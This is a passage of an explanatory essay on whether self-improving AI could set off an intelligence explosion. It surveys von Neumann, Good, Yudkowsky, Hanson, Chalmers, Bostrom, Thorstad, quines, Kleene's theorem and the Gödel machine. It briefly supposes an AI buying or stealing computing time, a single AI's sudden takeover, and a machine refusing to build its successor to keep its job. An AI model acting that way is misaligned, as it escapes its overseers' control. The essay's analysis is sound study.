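# Could an AI that can improve itself set off runaway growth in intelligence? The arguments and the evidence

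## The claim, where it came from and what it needs to be true

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI helps produce a better AI, which is then better at producing the next. An intelligence explosion is RSI strong enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less. If the progress comes only from better algorithms, data and code while the stock of computer chips stays fixed, it is called a software intelligence explosion. No intelligence explosion has happened. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says that no AI can yet design and develop its own successor without people. The essay adds that such an AI is not inevitable, but could arrive before most institutions are ready for it.

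One version of the idea is that some abilities may be intelligence-gated, meaning that a system gains them when its intelligence passes some threshold. The usual candidates are examining one's own thinking, rewriting one's own workings and designing a successor. On this view, an AI that gained such an ability would enter a feedback loop of ever faster improvement.

### Von Neumann's critical size

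The idea of a threshold came first, in the mathematician John von Neumann's 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, which discussed machines that build other machines. His threshold had little to do with intelligence. A machine tool makes parts simpler than itself, and it seems unable to do otherwise, since a builder needs a description of its product as well as the means to make it. Yet living things descend from far simpler ancestors. Von Neumann proposed that machines below a certain level of "complication" can build only less complicated machines, but that from that level up, some machines could copy themselves or build more complicated ones.

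He returned to the subject in five lectures at the University of Illinois in 1949. He wanted to find the minimum complexity that evolution by natural selection requires. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* explains that copying alone did not interest him much, because crystals copy themselves without growing any more complex. He now spoke of a "critical size", above which the building of machines by machines, "if properly arranged, can become explosive". He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate.

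Von Neumann had no definition of complication either. He described it loosely as the potential to do things, so his critical size is a threshold in what a machine can build. Applying it to intelligence requires a further argument. He also wrote only that a machine above the critical size "can" produce better machines, which doesn't imply that it will, or how fast.

Others applied the idea to intelligence. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted in 1966 that a rapid evolutionary process would begin once programs had "a genuine capacity for self-improvement" (quoted in Yampolskiy, 2015, *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*). He called that point a threshold and found it hard to say how close it was. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) revived von Neumann's version for current AI and proposed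 introspection as the ability that marks the threshold. They offer this as an analogy and a hypothesis, since nobody has a single measure of an AI system's complexity that could be used to define a critical size.

### Good's argument and the seed AI

The statistician I. J. Good supplied the feedback loop. The argument of Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, takes up only a few lines and comes apart into four premises and a conclusion:

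1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would be better designers in their turn, so the step would repeat.
5. Conclusion: an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

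Good never wrote the fourth line down. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord notes that the argument implicitly relies on repeating the design step, with a first AI creating a second, the second a third, and so on.

The first round of improvement is fairly secure. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, that machine should be able to improve on their work, because it far outdoes people at design, provided that a better machine is possible. Later rounds depend on two further conditions, which Good's definition of ultraintelligence doesn't guarantee. Each new machine has to be better at designing machines in particular, since a gain in chess or chemistry would not help. It also has to be better by enough to find the next improvement, which may be harder to find than the last.

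He also needed a first machine to start from, and here he relied on guesses about cost. If engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, he thought it fairly probable that they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money. Good (1962), in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, began with a machine as bright as a small lizard, went up to a human baby at many times the expense, and then to the baby Newton for a small percentage more. Both guesses depend on the assumption that the gap between an ordinary person and a genius is small on the scale of possible machines, but Good gave no measurements for it. He gave 1978 as the date for all this. He also considered that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave machines useful for looking things up but for little that takes real talent, though he thought this unlikely.

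A machine might also refuse to design a better one. Good mentions a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses because it does not want to lose its job. He replies that such a machine could instead improve itself little by little, by acquiring new equipment.

Good's loop starts well above human level. Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, proposed a lower starting point. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) uses the term "seed AI" for a system designed from the outset to understand, modify and recursively improve itself. Such a system can help build itself before it matches a person. Yudkowsky's example was the optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. A good programmer can do better on a short stretch of code, but the compiler is fast and unaffected by tedium,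 so programmers leave most of that work to it.

Yudkowsky did not think a seed AI could start from nothing. The design pays off only once the system has some intelligence to apply, and at first it would work on small parts of itself, against measures of success that its programmers supply. He described four stages in a system's grasp of its own code:

- It can rearrange code without changing the underlying algorithm, as a compiler does.
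- It can see that two different pieces of code serve the same purpose, and change the algorithm accordingly.
- It can connect a measure of usefulness to a particular algorithm, and so invent and test new ones.
- It has a concept of intelligence, and can trace a line from that concept through its own thinking down to the code.

This account has a series of thresholds, whereas von Neumann and Minsky had only one. Yudkowsky warned that even at the highest threshold, the system's inventions might be worse than those of its programmers.

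### What a present-day AI could change

Good and Yudkowsky wrote before anyone knew what kind of machine the argument would apply to. The leading candidate now is the language model, a program that produces text and computer code by repeatedly computing what is likely to come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output matches examples or scores well on tasks. The weights hold what the model has learned. Compute is the computing hardware, and time on it, that developers need to train, run or experiment on AI systems. A scaffold is the ordinary program around a language model that gives it tools, memory and instructions.

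"Improving itself" can mean several things. Zhang and colleagues sort current self-improving systems by the layer they change: the prompt (the text that tells the model what to do), the store of memories and skills, the weights, or the scaffold's code. A model that writes itself better instructions has changed much less than one that alters its weights, but both may be called self-improving.

### Four abilities that might be gated

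Good's 1962 essay briefly describes all four abilities that later writers treat as prerequisites for runaway growth. He planned to take a machine with the mind of a gifted child, "educate it and teach it its own construction", and then either ask it to design a larger and cheaper machine or let it improve itself. The four abilities are worth separating because a system could have one without the others.

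Self-reflection is a system's ability to form and use accurate information about its own workings or reasoning. People have it only in part. As Yudkowsky observes, we can think about our thoughts but not about our individual neurons, and nobody can watch a memory form. Yampolskiy adds a reason to doubt that more intelligence would be enough for full self-understanding. A squirrel cannot understand how a squirrel's brain works, and the same may be true at every level of intelligence if minds' complexity grows faster than their ability to understand it. The threshold for self-understanding would then rise as a system improved, and an AI that could at first analyse itself completely could even lose that ability.

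Self-modification means that a system changes its own code, weights or procedures. This doesn't require intelligence, and some computer viruses do it. The difficulty, if there is one, is in making changes that improve the system, and access to its own code is not enough for that. Yampolskiy points to human programmers, who can read their own DNA but still do not understand how it gives rise to their intelligence.

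Successor design means building a new, better system instead of altering the existing one. Anthropic divides the work of building a leading model into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, deciding what to try next). A system could do all of this without any special insight into itself, just as human engineers built language models by studying language models, without having to inspect their own brains first. Successor design would therefore remain possible even if AI systems had only a limited ability to examine themselves.

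The fourth ability is learning from others. Good expected to teach his machine much as one teaches a child, and wanted it to be fluent in ordinary language so that people could teach it quickly and it could later teach them. In humans, this ability supports cumulative culture, the knowledge and skill that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent alone. Knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, so culture grows faster and faster, but human brains stay roughly the same. Yudkowsky called this a weakly self-improving process and counted human evolution as another. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains would also improve the intelligence that produces them, and he knew of no example in nature.

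### Threshold, loop and runaway

Yampolskiy ranks self-changing software by how deep the change goes. At the lowest level, self-modification, the code changes without becoming more capable, as when a virus rewrites itself to escape detection. At the middle level, which Zhang and colleagues call weak recursive self-improvement (RSI), a system improves within a fixed method. A genetic algorithm does this by generating variants of a solution, keeping those that score best and repeating the process; after the easy gains, improvements become smaller and rarer. In strong RSI, the system gets better at improving itself and replaces its own method more than once. The standard theoretical example is the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Yampolskiy knew of no working example of strong RSI in 2015,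 and Zhang and colleagues found no deployed system in 2026 that had convincingly reached it.

Yampolskiy's account of true RSI, the top level, includes returns that do not diminish and improvements that grow larger over time. Under that definition, showing that an AI is capable of RSI settles the question of an explosion by definition. Ord uses the term much more broadly, to include cases where people still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. The broad sense is better for weighing evidence because it leaves open what happens once an AI starts contributing to its own improvement.

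The full claim combines three separate claims. The first is that some ability that matters for building better AI is absent below a certain level of intelligence and present above it. The second is that crossing this threshold starts a feedback loop, in which the AI uses its new ability to build a better AI, which has more of the same ability. The third is that each round of improvement makes the next come faster, over many rounds.

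Self-improvement can stall even when each improved version goes on to improve itself. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimising program run on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient, the second perhaps another 3%, and after a few more passes it gains nothing. With these illustrative figures, the first two passes together yield about 24%, which is nearly all the program will ever gain. It has become a faster optimiser without learning any new ways to optimise, so it runs out of things to fix. If every pass had brought 20%, ten passes would have made the program about six times as efficient. Even that would be steady growth rather than a runaway if each pass took as long as the one before.

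Yudkowsky saw the same difficulty in seed AI. A first improvement may let the system go back and improve a part it has already worked on, but this second round won't necessarily make a third possible. If the system has rebuilt only a few small components, the second round will have only a small effect.

Limits outside the system could also stop a loop. Anthropic lists the supply of chips and electricity among the things that might stall AI progress, though it considers a stall unlikely. Good's remedy for the reluctant machine, new equipment, is subject to this limit. Yampolskiy would not count that remedy as RSI, because he says that a system that buys more memory has not become better at improving itself, whereas one that invents a faster kind of memory has.

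One of the three claims can be false while another is true. Humans may have crossed a threshold that apes did not and still be unable to rewrite their own brains. AI tools may speed up AI research gradually, creating a feedback loop without a threshold. That gradual start could in principle still lead to runaway growth. Evidence against a threshold is therefore not evidence against an intelligence explosion, and finding a threshold would do little to show that an explosion would follow.

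Different kinds of evidence bear on different claims:

| Kind of evidence | What it can test |
|---|---|
| Arguments about what intelligence is | All three claims, for gaps in the reasoning; arguments supply no measurements |
| Proofs about programs that describe and rewrite themselves | Threshold: what a program needs in order to hold and use its own description |
| Growth equations | Runaway: whether a closed loop speeds up or fades, given a figure for the returns to research |
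| Comparisons of apes and humans | Threshold: whether a larger brain brought new abilities or more of the old ones |
| Archaeology, experiments and models of cumulative culture | Threshold and loop, for learning from others |
| The history of writing, science and economic growth | Loop and runaway, with human brains roughly constant |
| Experiments on AI systems that examine or modify themselves | Threshold, for self-reflection and self-modification; also whether short loops fade |
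| Tests of AI systems as AI researchers | Threshold, for successor design |
| Records and interviews from AI companies | Loop: whether help from one AI brings the next one sooner |

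## Arguments from what intelligence is, and the replies

Good did not explain why each new machine would be enough of a better designer to find the next improvement. Later writers tried to explain this by asking what intelligence is and how it grows. In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the question in a long series of blog posts, later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for an AI's sudden leap in ability.

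### Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion

Yudkowsky wanted to explain how steady effort can produce sudden jumps. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, described three ways, and his next post added recursion:

- In a cascade, one development opens the way to a different one. Farming led to regular trade, trade to records of debt, and those records to writing.
- In a cycle, the same step repeats and its output becomes its next input. Someone turns a potato and an hour's work into a potato clock, sells it for two potatoes and starts again.
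- An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems cheaper to solve, as calculus did.
- In recursion, the improvements change the process that produces improvements.

One insight can lead to others, but repeating the same insight brings no further gain. Nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus twice as powerful. A self-improving AI faces the same difficulty. It cannot apply one software improvement to the same line of code over and over, so it has to find a new one each time.

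Most of Yudkowsky's case rests on recursion, which he had already found lacking in evolution and human culture. Natural selection produced the innovations in evolution, and the human brain produced those in culture, but each was a "protected" level that stayed almost unchanged. The exceptions were rare developments, such as sex and writing, that improved the process a little. An AI that could rewrite its own design would have no protected level. Yudkowsky therefore distrusted forecasts that extrapolate from past growth, since a nearly fixed kind of mind produced that growth.

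A program that can revise itself may still stop improving. Yudkowsky's example was EURISKO, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. It could revise its rules of thumb, including the rules it used for revising rules. It made some useful changes and then stopped making progress, which Yudkowsky attributed to a lack of insight. Hanson concluded more generally that a system might have full power to change itself without "the wisdom to usefully make such changes". Yudkowsky agreed about weak systems, and compared them to a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain. They disagreed about what a system would do once it understood its own design.

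### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, recast the dispute as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment". An AI uses its thinking to get better algorithms or more computing power, which let it think more or better. The question is how much thinking it gains for each unit it puts in. He illustrated this with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942.

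When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If k is 0.9994, a thousand neutrons lead to 999.4 in the next generation, and if k is 1.0006, they lead to 1,000.6. The difference is trivial over one generation, but after about 1,155 generations the first population has halved and the second has doubled. After ten times as many generations, the first has shrunk to a thousandth of its original size and the second has grown a thousandfold.

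Fermi had calculated that the pile's chain reaction would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks. With layer 57 in place, his team drew out a neutron-absorbing rod in stages. Each time, the neutron count rose and then levelled off, until the final stage, when it kept rising. It doubled every two minutes until Fermi shut the pile down after 28 minutes.

The 57th layer was no different in kind from the 56th. If self-improvement works at all like this, a gradual gain in ordinary research skill could tip an AI from diminishing returns into growing ones, without any new ability that appears only above a certain level of intelligence. A sudden change in the outcome would therefore be poor evidence that the AI's mind had changed suddenly.

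How fast the reaction grew depended on when the neutrons arrived. About 0.6% of them came late, from the slow breakdown of fission products. Counting only the prompt neutrons, which were released immediately, k was 0.9946, so the reaction would have died out without the late ones and could grow only as fast as they arrived. If k had been 1.0006 from prompt neutrons alone, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast as it did. Yudkowsky compares prompt neutrons to gains that an AI can reinvest at once, by rewriting its software or by buying or stealing computing time, and delayed neutrons to gains that need a new chip factory. A self-improvement loop that had to wait for chips might sustain itself and still leave people years to react.

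The pile also shows what a loop can do when k is below 1. The neutron count levelled off instead of falling to zero because uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and the pile multiplied that steady supply. Human researchers could likewise provide a steady supply of progress for AI to multiply. If k were 0.5, each unit of human progress would yield another half unit through AI assistance, then another quarter, and so on, for a total of two units. If k were 0.9, the total would be ten. AI could make research ten times as productive while k stayed below 1, but progress would still peter out if the people left. A speedup in a company's research therefore does not by itself show that progress would continue without them.

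Yudkowsky said that he intended no argument by analogy, and the comparison assumes a good deal. Neutrons are all alike, but discoveries have no common unit. In a short run of the pile, k barely changes, whereas an AI's k might fall as it exhausted the easy improvements or rise as it became better at finding them. An AI might also find a way around an obstacle, which uranium cannot do with a control rod. Most importantly, Fermi understood uranium atoms well enough to predict when k would pass 1, and nobody has a comparable theory of thinking. *New report*, a post introducing the 2013 paper, lists the minimal conditions for starting a "foom" as a "great open uncertainty".

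Yudkowsky laid out three cases. In the "fizzle", returns grow only with the logarithm of effort. If 1,000 units of work bring 3 units of improvement (the base-10 logarithm), reinvesting those 3 raises the return to just 3.0013, and further rounds add almost nothing. In the "combustion", AI joins a world economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and growth speeds up gradually. In the "explosion", an AI gets large returns that it can reinvest quickly. Yudkowsky favoured the explosion, partly because he read the evolution of human intelligence as showing no slowdown.

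Hanson is close to the combustion view. He wrote that if you model two things that speed each other up and leave out everything else, the mathematics will give growth to infinity. Real economies have dozens of interacting factors and usually end up with steady exponential growth. For an explosion, the loop between AI and AI research would have to be much stronger than everything that damps it. Yudkowsky answered that the damping should set in well above human level, because human thinking has so many visible flaws. By his estimate, correcting them could speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson replied that he could see that a car's bumper was too heavy without knowing how to make a car. Hanson has the stronger argument here, because visible flaws are good evidence that better minds are possible but little evidence of how hard they are to design.

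### Does a better mind build a proportionally better mind?

The philosopher David Chalmers gave Good's argument its most careful form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

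1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.
4. Therefore there will be AI++.

Each line of the argument includes the condition that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their abilities. A war, a ban, or a machine's own reluctance to build its successor might stop them. Chalmers thinks a lack of will is the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion.

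The third line depends on what he calls the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine is 10% more intelligent than its maker, the best machine it can design is at least 10% more intelligent than the best its maker could design. Repeating that step 49 times gives a hundredfold gain. If instead a 10% gain leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%. Both series start with the same 10% gain, so seeing an AI improve on its maker's work once would not be enough to tell which series had begun.

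Proportionality alone doesn't produce a runaway either. If every generation takes two years, the 49 steps take 98 years. Chalmers gets acceleration by adding a second process, in which each machine is also twice as fast as the last. The generations then take two years, one year, six months and so on, and any number of them fits into four years. By the 49th step, though, the machines would have to run more than 500 trillion times as fast as the first. Chalmers accepts that physics would end such a series, but he sees little reason to think people are anywhere near the limit.

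His argument for proportionality is brief. He says that small differences in design ability between people can make large differences to what they design. For example, Alan Turing helped give the world the computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this step in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He points out that the example comes from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still there to make, so it is not evidence about the fortieth round of self-improvement. The example also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing, though some of Turing's contemporaries were surely more intelligent than he was and far less able to design a computer. And Turing's machines could not design anything, so the example does not show one generation of machines designing the next.

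Chalmers had already replied that the argument doesn't need intelligence to be a single quantity. It needs some ability that amplifies itself, for which he suggests programming, and some link between that ability and others that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. He also needs proportionality to hold only for one type of system and for a limited number of rounds. These changes make the premise easier to believe and test, but they don't answer Thorstad's complaint that one early example cannot support a long series.

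### Bostrom's ratio and the supply of good ideas

In Thorstad's account, the philosopher Nick Bostrom says in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the rate at which an AI's intelligence grows equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to raise the system's intelligence by one unit.

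Suppose the AI does the design work, so that doubling its intelligence doubles the optimisation power. If recalcitrance stays the same, every doubling of intelligence takes as long as the one before. If recalcitrance halves with each doubling, the next doubling takes half the time, and growth runs away. If recalcitrance doubles, the next doubling takes twice as long. Bostrom argued for the second case. In his model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

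His evidence was that computing capacity had been doubling about every 18 months. If engineers' efforts had stayed roughly constant, each extra unit must have become easier to gain. Thorstad replies that the effort was far from constant. He cites an estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, took 18 times as much research by 2014 as in 1971, and concludes that recalcitrance rose.

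The research effort needed for each doubling rose, but Bostrom's ratio measures effort per unit gained. At one doubling every two years, there were about 21 doublings in that period. Each took only about 15% more research than the last but added twice as many transistors, so the effort per transistor fell enormously. Thorstad's stronger objection is that transistors are not intelligence. The largest chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent.

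Thorstad's broader objection is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. New drug approvals in the United States fell from over 40 per billion dollars of research in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI ones would not help, because good ideas become scarcer no matter who is looking for them.

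That is a good reason to expect each improvement to require more research. Whether each one also takes longer depends on how fast the supply of researchers grows. When AI software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling of efficiency then takes less time than the last if it needs 50% more research, but more time if it needs three times as much. Diminishing returns are therefore compatible with an intelligence explosion if they are not too steep, and Thorstad acknowledges that many arguments for an explosion already account for them.

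Bottlenecks are a different kind of limit, because extra researchers may not relieve them. Thorstad notes that if nine-tenths of a process takes no time and the last tenth cannot be sped up, the whole process runs only ten times as fast. Chip factories and power stations are obvious candidates for that last tenth. This is a serious objection to the hypothesis he is addressing, that machines will become many orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. It has less force against a smaller intelligence explosion, since a tenfold speed-up would fit five years of AI progress into six months.

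Thorstad also argues that adding computing power brings disappointing gains. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and modelling oil reservoirs, he reports, exponential growth in computing brought only linear growth in performance. This result depends partly on how performance is measured. Chess ratings are logarithmic, with every 400 extra points multiplying a player's odds of winning by about ten, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in odds. Chalmers had noticed the same problem with his own argument, which, if it works on one scale of intelligence, will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. Choosing a scale can't settle the matter, because the self-improvement loop depends on how much sooner the better system delivers the next improvement, and that can be measured in time without a scale of intelligence.

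### One mind or a whole economy

In Good's argument, a single machine designs a single successor. Hanson doubts that progress ever works that way. He says most tools need a few famous insights and thousands of small ones, which come from a large community of makers and users. He used the career of Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of personal computing, to argue that even a team with the right key ideas doesn't get far ahead of everyone else. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he describes innovation in general the same way, as "lots of little things" with an occasional bigger one.

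Yudkowsky thinks that designing a mind depends mostly on deep insights, so a small group, or one AI, could find what everyone else had missed, and one system could get far ahead of the rest. In Hanson's view, a lone AI would be like a lone inventor cut off from the rest of the economy. But his view doesn't rule out an explosion spread across many systems. AI developers can run thousands of copies of one model, and those copies might produce many small innovations. His objection is stronger against a sudden takeover by a single AI than against a general acceleration in which AI does more and more of the inventing.

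In a related objection, the AI researcher François Chollet argues that intelligence depends on environment and culture, so improving a brain or a program improves only one part of what makes a mind capable. Thorstad mentions Chollet's formal definition as one way to make intelligence measurable. It defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it starts with, what it has experienced and how unfamiliar the tasks are. By that definition, an excellent learner would gain few skills if it had nothing new to learn from.

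A remark by Yudkowsky in the 2008 debate weakens arguments that rest heavily on culture. Try telling chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment, he wrote, "and see how far you get". The advice transformed human knowledge, but only because human brains could use it. What people can achieve seems to depend on brains and culture together, as the area of a field depends on both its length and its width. An AI also starts with access to much of human culture in text. Bostrom thought that a system might leap ahead by absorbing something like the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad replies that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and that it has taken us only as far as we are now. To go further, an AI would need new knowledge, and where that required physical experiments, it would have to wait for the results as anyone else would.

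### Whose self is improving?

By November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was predicting that AIs as good as the best human AI researchers were only a couple of months away. The writer Eryk Salvaggio was unconvinced. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), he asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. A model gets better because something outside it supplies a signal of success, such as a test that code passes or fails. Developers can automate that signal for programming and much of mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Salvaggio argues that this doesn't mean they can automate it for choosing a research question or recognising a dead end.

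He compares a fully closed loop to a microphone held up to its own loudspeaker, which soon produces only a howl. Many AI agents are copies of one trained model, so a thousand of them may not provide a thousand different points of view. This is a problem for the reply to Hanson above, because an economy's many small innovations come from people with different knowledge and goals.

The "self" in self-improvement can be defined in several ways. It could mean only one model's weights, which excludes nearly everything that improves the model, including the data, the chips and the tests. It could also mean a whole company, including its staff, but self-improvement in that sense is nothing new. Hanson pointed out in 2008 that tools have always helped to make better tools, and that most such bursts of mutual improvement soon run out. Both definitions are legitimate, but we can infer little about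 one from a claim about the other. The microphone comparison, for instance, applies only to a loop that takes in nothing new, so it doesn't apply to AI systems that run new experiments and collect new data, even if no person is involved.

In an AI company, human brains are what Yudkowsky calls a protected level: they still do part of the inventing, but they do not improve from one model to the next. The answer depends on how much of the work still needs them and whether progress has to wait for that part. Salvaggio suspects that the remaining human part is the hard one. He cites a 2026 experiment in which AI agents handled the engineering of research projects but kept going after their approach had plainly failed. The experiment is evidence about the agents of 2026, and neither it nor Patel's forecast of success can establish whether a better model would fail in the same way.

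### What argument cannot supply

Reasoning alone can show that some inferences fail. For example, a first improvement doesn't guarantee a tenth, and growth won't necessarily stall just because returns diminish. Reasoning can also rule out infinite growth, since physics forbids it. But it can't settle how large the speed-up would be, from modest to very large, because that depends on quantities that can't be worked out from the concept of intelligence, such as whether the next doubling of software efficiency takes 50% more research or three times as much.

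Researchers could test the proportionality thesis by giving successive AI models the same chips and the same research task, and checking whether gains in general ability carry over to the design of better models. To address the dispute over recalcitrance, they would need records of how much research each equal step in AI software has taken. They could look for bottlenecks by timing the stages of AI development and seeing which get shorter when AI does the work. The hardest quantity to measure is k, because while people are still contributing, a loop with k just below 1 can look much the same as one with k just above it, as Fermi's pile did when the neutron count rose before levelling off.

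## Proofs about programs that describe and rewrite themselves

Mathematics gives exact answers to parts of the question of whether a program can examine and rewrite itself, though how fast an AI could improve itself has to be measured. The mathematical results bear on whether self-reflection and self-modification require some minimum level of intelligence.

### A description used twice

Self-description seems to lead to an infinite regress. If a machine contains a complete description of itself, that description is part of the machine, so it must include a description of the description, and so on. Von Neumann found a way out, which he explained in his Illinois lectures. He imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of simple parts, such as girders, muscles that contract and organs that weld things together. The machine has a tape and three units:

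- The constructor reads a description on a tape and builds whatever it describes.
- The copier duplicates any tape without interpreting it.
- The controller switches the other two on in turn.

The tape describes the three units but not itself. First the copier makes a second copy of the tape. The constructor then uses up one copy to build a new set of units, and the controller attaches the remaining copy to the new machine and releases it. The offspring has everything its parent had and can repeat the process. There is no regress, because the machine uses the tape once as instructions and once as data to copy.

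The tape can also describe an extra device that the parent lacks. The parent then builds offspring with more working parts than it has, though the plan for the device was already on its tape. In von Neumann's scheme, new plans come from random changes. Offspring inherit a change to the description of the extra device, but a change to the description of the three basic units usually makes them sterile. The design explains how a machine can pass on an improvement, but not how it could devise one.

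How complicated such a machine must be depends on what it has to do. Von Neumann's later version worked on a grid of cells. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, explains that its constructor had to read the description of any inactive arrangement of cells, build it in blank space and switch it on. Zhang and colleagues note that later designers made much simpler self-reproducing loops by giving up the ability to build arbitrary machines. Von Neumann's critical size is therefore not a fixed number that researchers could look for in an AI.

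### Programs that print themselves

The same trick works in software. Programmers call a program that prints its own code a quine. This one, in the language Python, is 41 characters long:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The text in quotation marks is a template with a gap, written `%r`. The final command prints the template with a quoted copy of itself in the gap. (The doubled percent sign prints as a single one.) Like von Neumann's tape, the template is used in two ways, as the pattern for what to print and as the text that fills the gap.

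The logician Stephen Kleene had proved a far more general result in 1938, now known as his second recursion theorem. Take any rule that turns programs into programs, provided that a computer can carry it out and that it always finishes. Then there is some program that behaves exactly like its own transformed version. To put this in symbols, give every program a number and write φₑ for the function that program e computes. For every total computable function f, there is an e such that

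φₑ ≃ φ_f(e)

"Total" means f gives an answer for every input, and ≃ means the two programs give the same results for every input. If f turns each program x into a program that prints x, then e is a quine.

To prove this, for any program u, let d(u) be the program that runs u on u's own number, treats the result as the number of another program, and runs that program. Let v be the program that computes f(d(u)) from u, and let e = d(v). By definition, e runs v on v's own number, gets f(d(v)), which is f(e), and runs that program.

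A program can therefore obtain its own complete source code and do anything computable with it, such as measuring it, running it for a while or writing a changed version. The theorem does not guarantee that the changed version will be better.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, combined self-description with a standard of improvement. His design works as follows:

1. The initial code contains a problem solver, which deals with the outside world and may be bad at it, and a proof searcher, which runs alongside.
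2. A utility function scores the machine's prospects. In the standard case this is the total reward it can expect from now until the end of its life, u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)], where r(t) is the reward at step t and T is the last step.
3. A set of axioms describes the hardware, the rewards and costs, whatever the designers know about the environment, and the initial code itself. Including the code causes no regress, for the same reason that quines are possible.
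4. The proof searcher generates possible rewrites and attempts at proofs. It looks for a proof that switching to a particular rewrite at a particular time has higher utility than not switching.
5. When it finds one, it checks that there is still time to act and hands control to the rewrite, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher and even the utility function.

Schmidhuber proved that if the axioms are consistent, every such switch is "globally optimal", meaning that switching now has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different rewrite later. This is because the machine compares switching with continuing to search, and the value of continuing already accounts for any better rewrite it would find. The value of switching also accounts for all the rewrites that would follow.

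The theorem covers the rewrites the machine makes, but doesn't guarantee that it will make any. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine must ignore rewrites it cannot prove to be improvements and, in practice, those it cannot prove in time. The rewrites are also optimal only relative to the machine's axioms. If the axioms describe the world wrongly, the machine could make a harmful rewrite on the basis of a valid proof.

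The search is a serious practical problem. The initial searcher tries small programs that write proofs, and it gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If there are 10 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets one part in 10²⁰ of the time. The searcher may then need around 10²⁰ times as many steps as that program would take on its own, and a computer that performs a billion steps a second needs more than 3,000 years for 10²⁰ steps. Schmidhuber points out that the machine could rewrite its searcher to remove such delays, but the slow searcher would have to find that first rewrite.

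*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raises a different objection, that AI has succeeded by moving from logic to statistical learning. A proof about an uncertain environment depends on assumed probabilities, so it is no more reliable than a statistical estimate. Schmidhuber answers such doubts by adding the axioms of probability theory, but the designers must still choose the probabilities. More recent systems named after his design, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, test their rewrites on benchmarks instead of proving them useful.

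### Trusting a successor

Even with unlimited time, a machine that requires proof before acting has a problem when its successor will also act on proofs. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, studied this in a design close to the Gödel machine. Their agent has a safe default action. A component that the agent doesn't fully trust suggests alternatives, each with a proof that it is at least as good as the default. The agent acts on a suggestion only after checking the proof.

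Suppose the agent is considering a successor of the same design. It can't foresee everything the successor will do, but it can show that the successor will depart from the default only with a proof that doing so is safe. To approve the successor, it also needs the principle that any action their shared logic proves safe is in fact safe.

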